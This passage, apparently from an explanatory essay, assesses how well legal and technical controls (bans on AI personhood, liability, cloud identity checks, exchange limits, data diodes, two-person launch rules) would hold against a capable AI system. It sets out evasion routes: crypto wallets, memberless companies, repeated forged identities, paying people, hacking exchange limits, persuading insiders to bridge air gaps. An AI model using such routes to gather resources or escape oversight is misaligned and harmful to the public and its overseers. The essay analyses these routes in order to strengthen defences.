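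Little public evidence shows how many harmful orders screening has prevented, partly because few people place such orders. The trial by Hong and colleagues also suggests that materials aren't the only obstacle. The main gap is coverage, because a supplier that refuses a suspicious order protects the public only if the buyer can't get the same thing from a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

### Property, contracts and liability

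An AI system can't legally own anything, because no country generally recognises one as a legal person. A company is a legal person, which is why it can hold a bank account, sign a lease and appear in court. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or running companies. Banks, land registries and courts already have to check which person or company they are dealing with.

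The rule makes an AI system slower to acquire resources, as Grace suggested when she compared Alice and Bob. The agent Luna could choose the stock for Andon Market, but people had to sign the lease. The rule does much less to stop an AI system from possessing assets than from owning them. Anyone or anything with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and the network doesn't check whether the spender is a person. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may even allow a company with no human members, whose founding agreement commits it to do what a program decides. If he is right, an AI system could act through a company that the law recognises as a person, even where the state refuses to recognise AI as one.

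Liability law can hold the people who deploy a system responsible for the harm it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. If the airline had won, companies could have escaped responsibility by leaving decisions to software. Under new EU rules, software will also count as a product from December 9, 2026, so its makers can be liable for harm from a defect even if nobody proves negligence.

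Liability gives too little protection against very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $50 million runs an AI system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage:

- expected damage to everyone: $10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million a year
- expected cost to the company: $50 million ÷ 1,000 = $50,000 a year

A company that considered only its own costs would spend at most $50,000 a year to remove a risk that costs society $10 million a year. A law could require the company to carry liability insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to check what the system can reach, but liability is no use against extinction.

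### Which controls depend on honest identification

| Control | Who checks what | Legal force in late 2026 | Main gap | Depends on honest identification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | Brokers check each order against limits | Binding in the US | Firms may not comply, as at Knight | Partly, because limits apply to each customer |
| Price limits | Exchanges check prices | Binding in the US | Slow or widely spread errors | No |
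| Human control of nuclear launch | Each nuclear-armed state checks itself | US policy and political statements, with no treaty | No inspections | Yes, to confirm that an order is genuine |
| Guidance on power and water | Utilities check their own connections | Voluntary | People can carry software in | No, for a one-way link |
| EU AI Act duties | Makers and utilities check safety components | None until December 2, 2027 | Older systems and unclear scope | No |
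| Checks on cloud customers | Providers check who is renting | Mostly voluntary | False identities and hired people | Yes |
| DNA screening | Suppliers check customers and orders | Mostly voluntary | Suppliers that don't screen | Partly, because suppliers also check the order |
| No legal personality for AI | Banks, registries and courts check who is acting | General law | Hired people, companies and digital currency | Yes |
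| Liability | Courts decide who must pay | Binding, with rules that vary by country | Companies that can't pay | Yes, to find the deployer |

If an AI system could forge any document and imitate any voice, online identity checks would offer little protection, even if they caught most attempts, because the system could keep trying. If a check catches 95% of false identities and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% after 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 99.4% after 100. A provider could make each attempt harder by requiring a deposit or a visit in person. That would help against an agent working alone, but not much against one that could pay people to turn up.

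Price and capital limits would be harder to defeat, because forged papers don't change the price or size of an order. But software enforces these limits, and an AI system that broke into the exchange's computers might change them. Models as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra make this a more serious possibility than it was when the SEC wrote its rule. An exchange can reduce the danger by keeping the limits on a separate computer that the trading systems can't alter.

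The effectiveness of physical separation depends least on how intelligent the AI system is. A data diode lets data through in only one direction, and no amount of planning can change that. A capable system would have to go around it, most likely by persuading someone inside to connect a cable or plug in a drive. With luck, a simple worm can get in through the same cable or drive. Separation also fails if the plant's own managers add a connection to save money.

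Requiring a second person to turn a key also remains an effective control if the two people judge independently. Suppose each officer would wrongly confirm one false alarm in ten. If they have separate evidence, both will wrongly confirm about one in a hundred. If they look at the same screen, and an AI system or a fault has put a convincing error on it, both may be wrong nearly one time in ten, so the second key adds almost no protection. The second person therefore needs a separate source of information, such as the radar Stanislav Petrov had in 1983 or a gauge on the pipe, and the authority to refuse.

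The people guarding these systems should also check what their controls have in common. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one route to disaster, but that anyone claiming that the overall risk is lower must first examine other routes and shared weaknesses. If banks, brokers and cloud companies all use the same firm to verify documents, an AI system that learns to fool that firm gets past the document checks at all of them.

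A limit on quantity can make a weak identity check much more useful. Suppose a cloud company lets each new customer rent at most 8 chips in the first month, and an AI agent needs 800. The agent would have to pass the check under 100 false names. If 5% of its attempts succeed, it would need about 2,000 attempts on average, compared with 20 if one account were enough. The company is far more likely to notice 2,000 strange applications.
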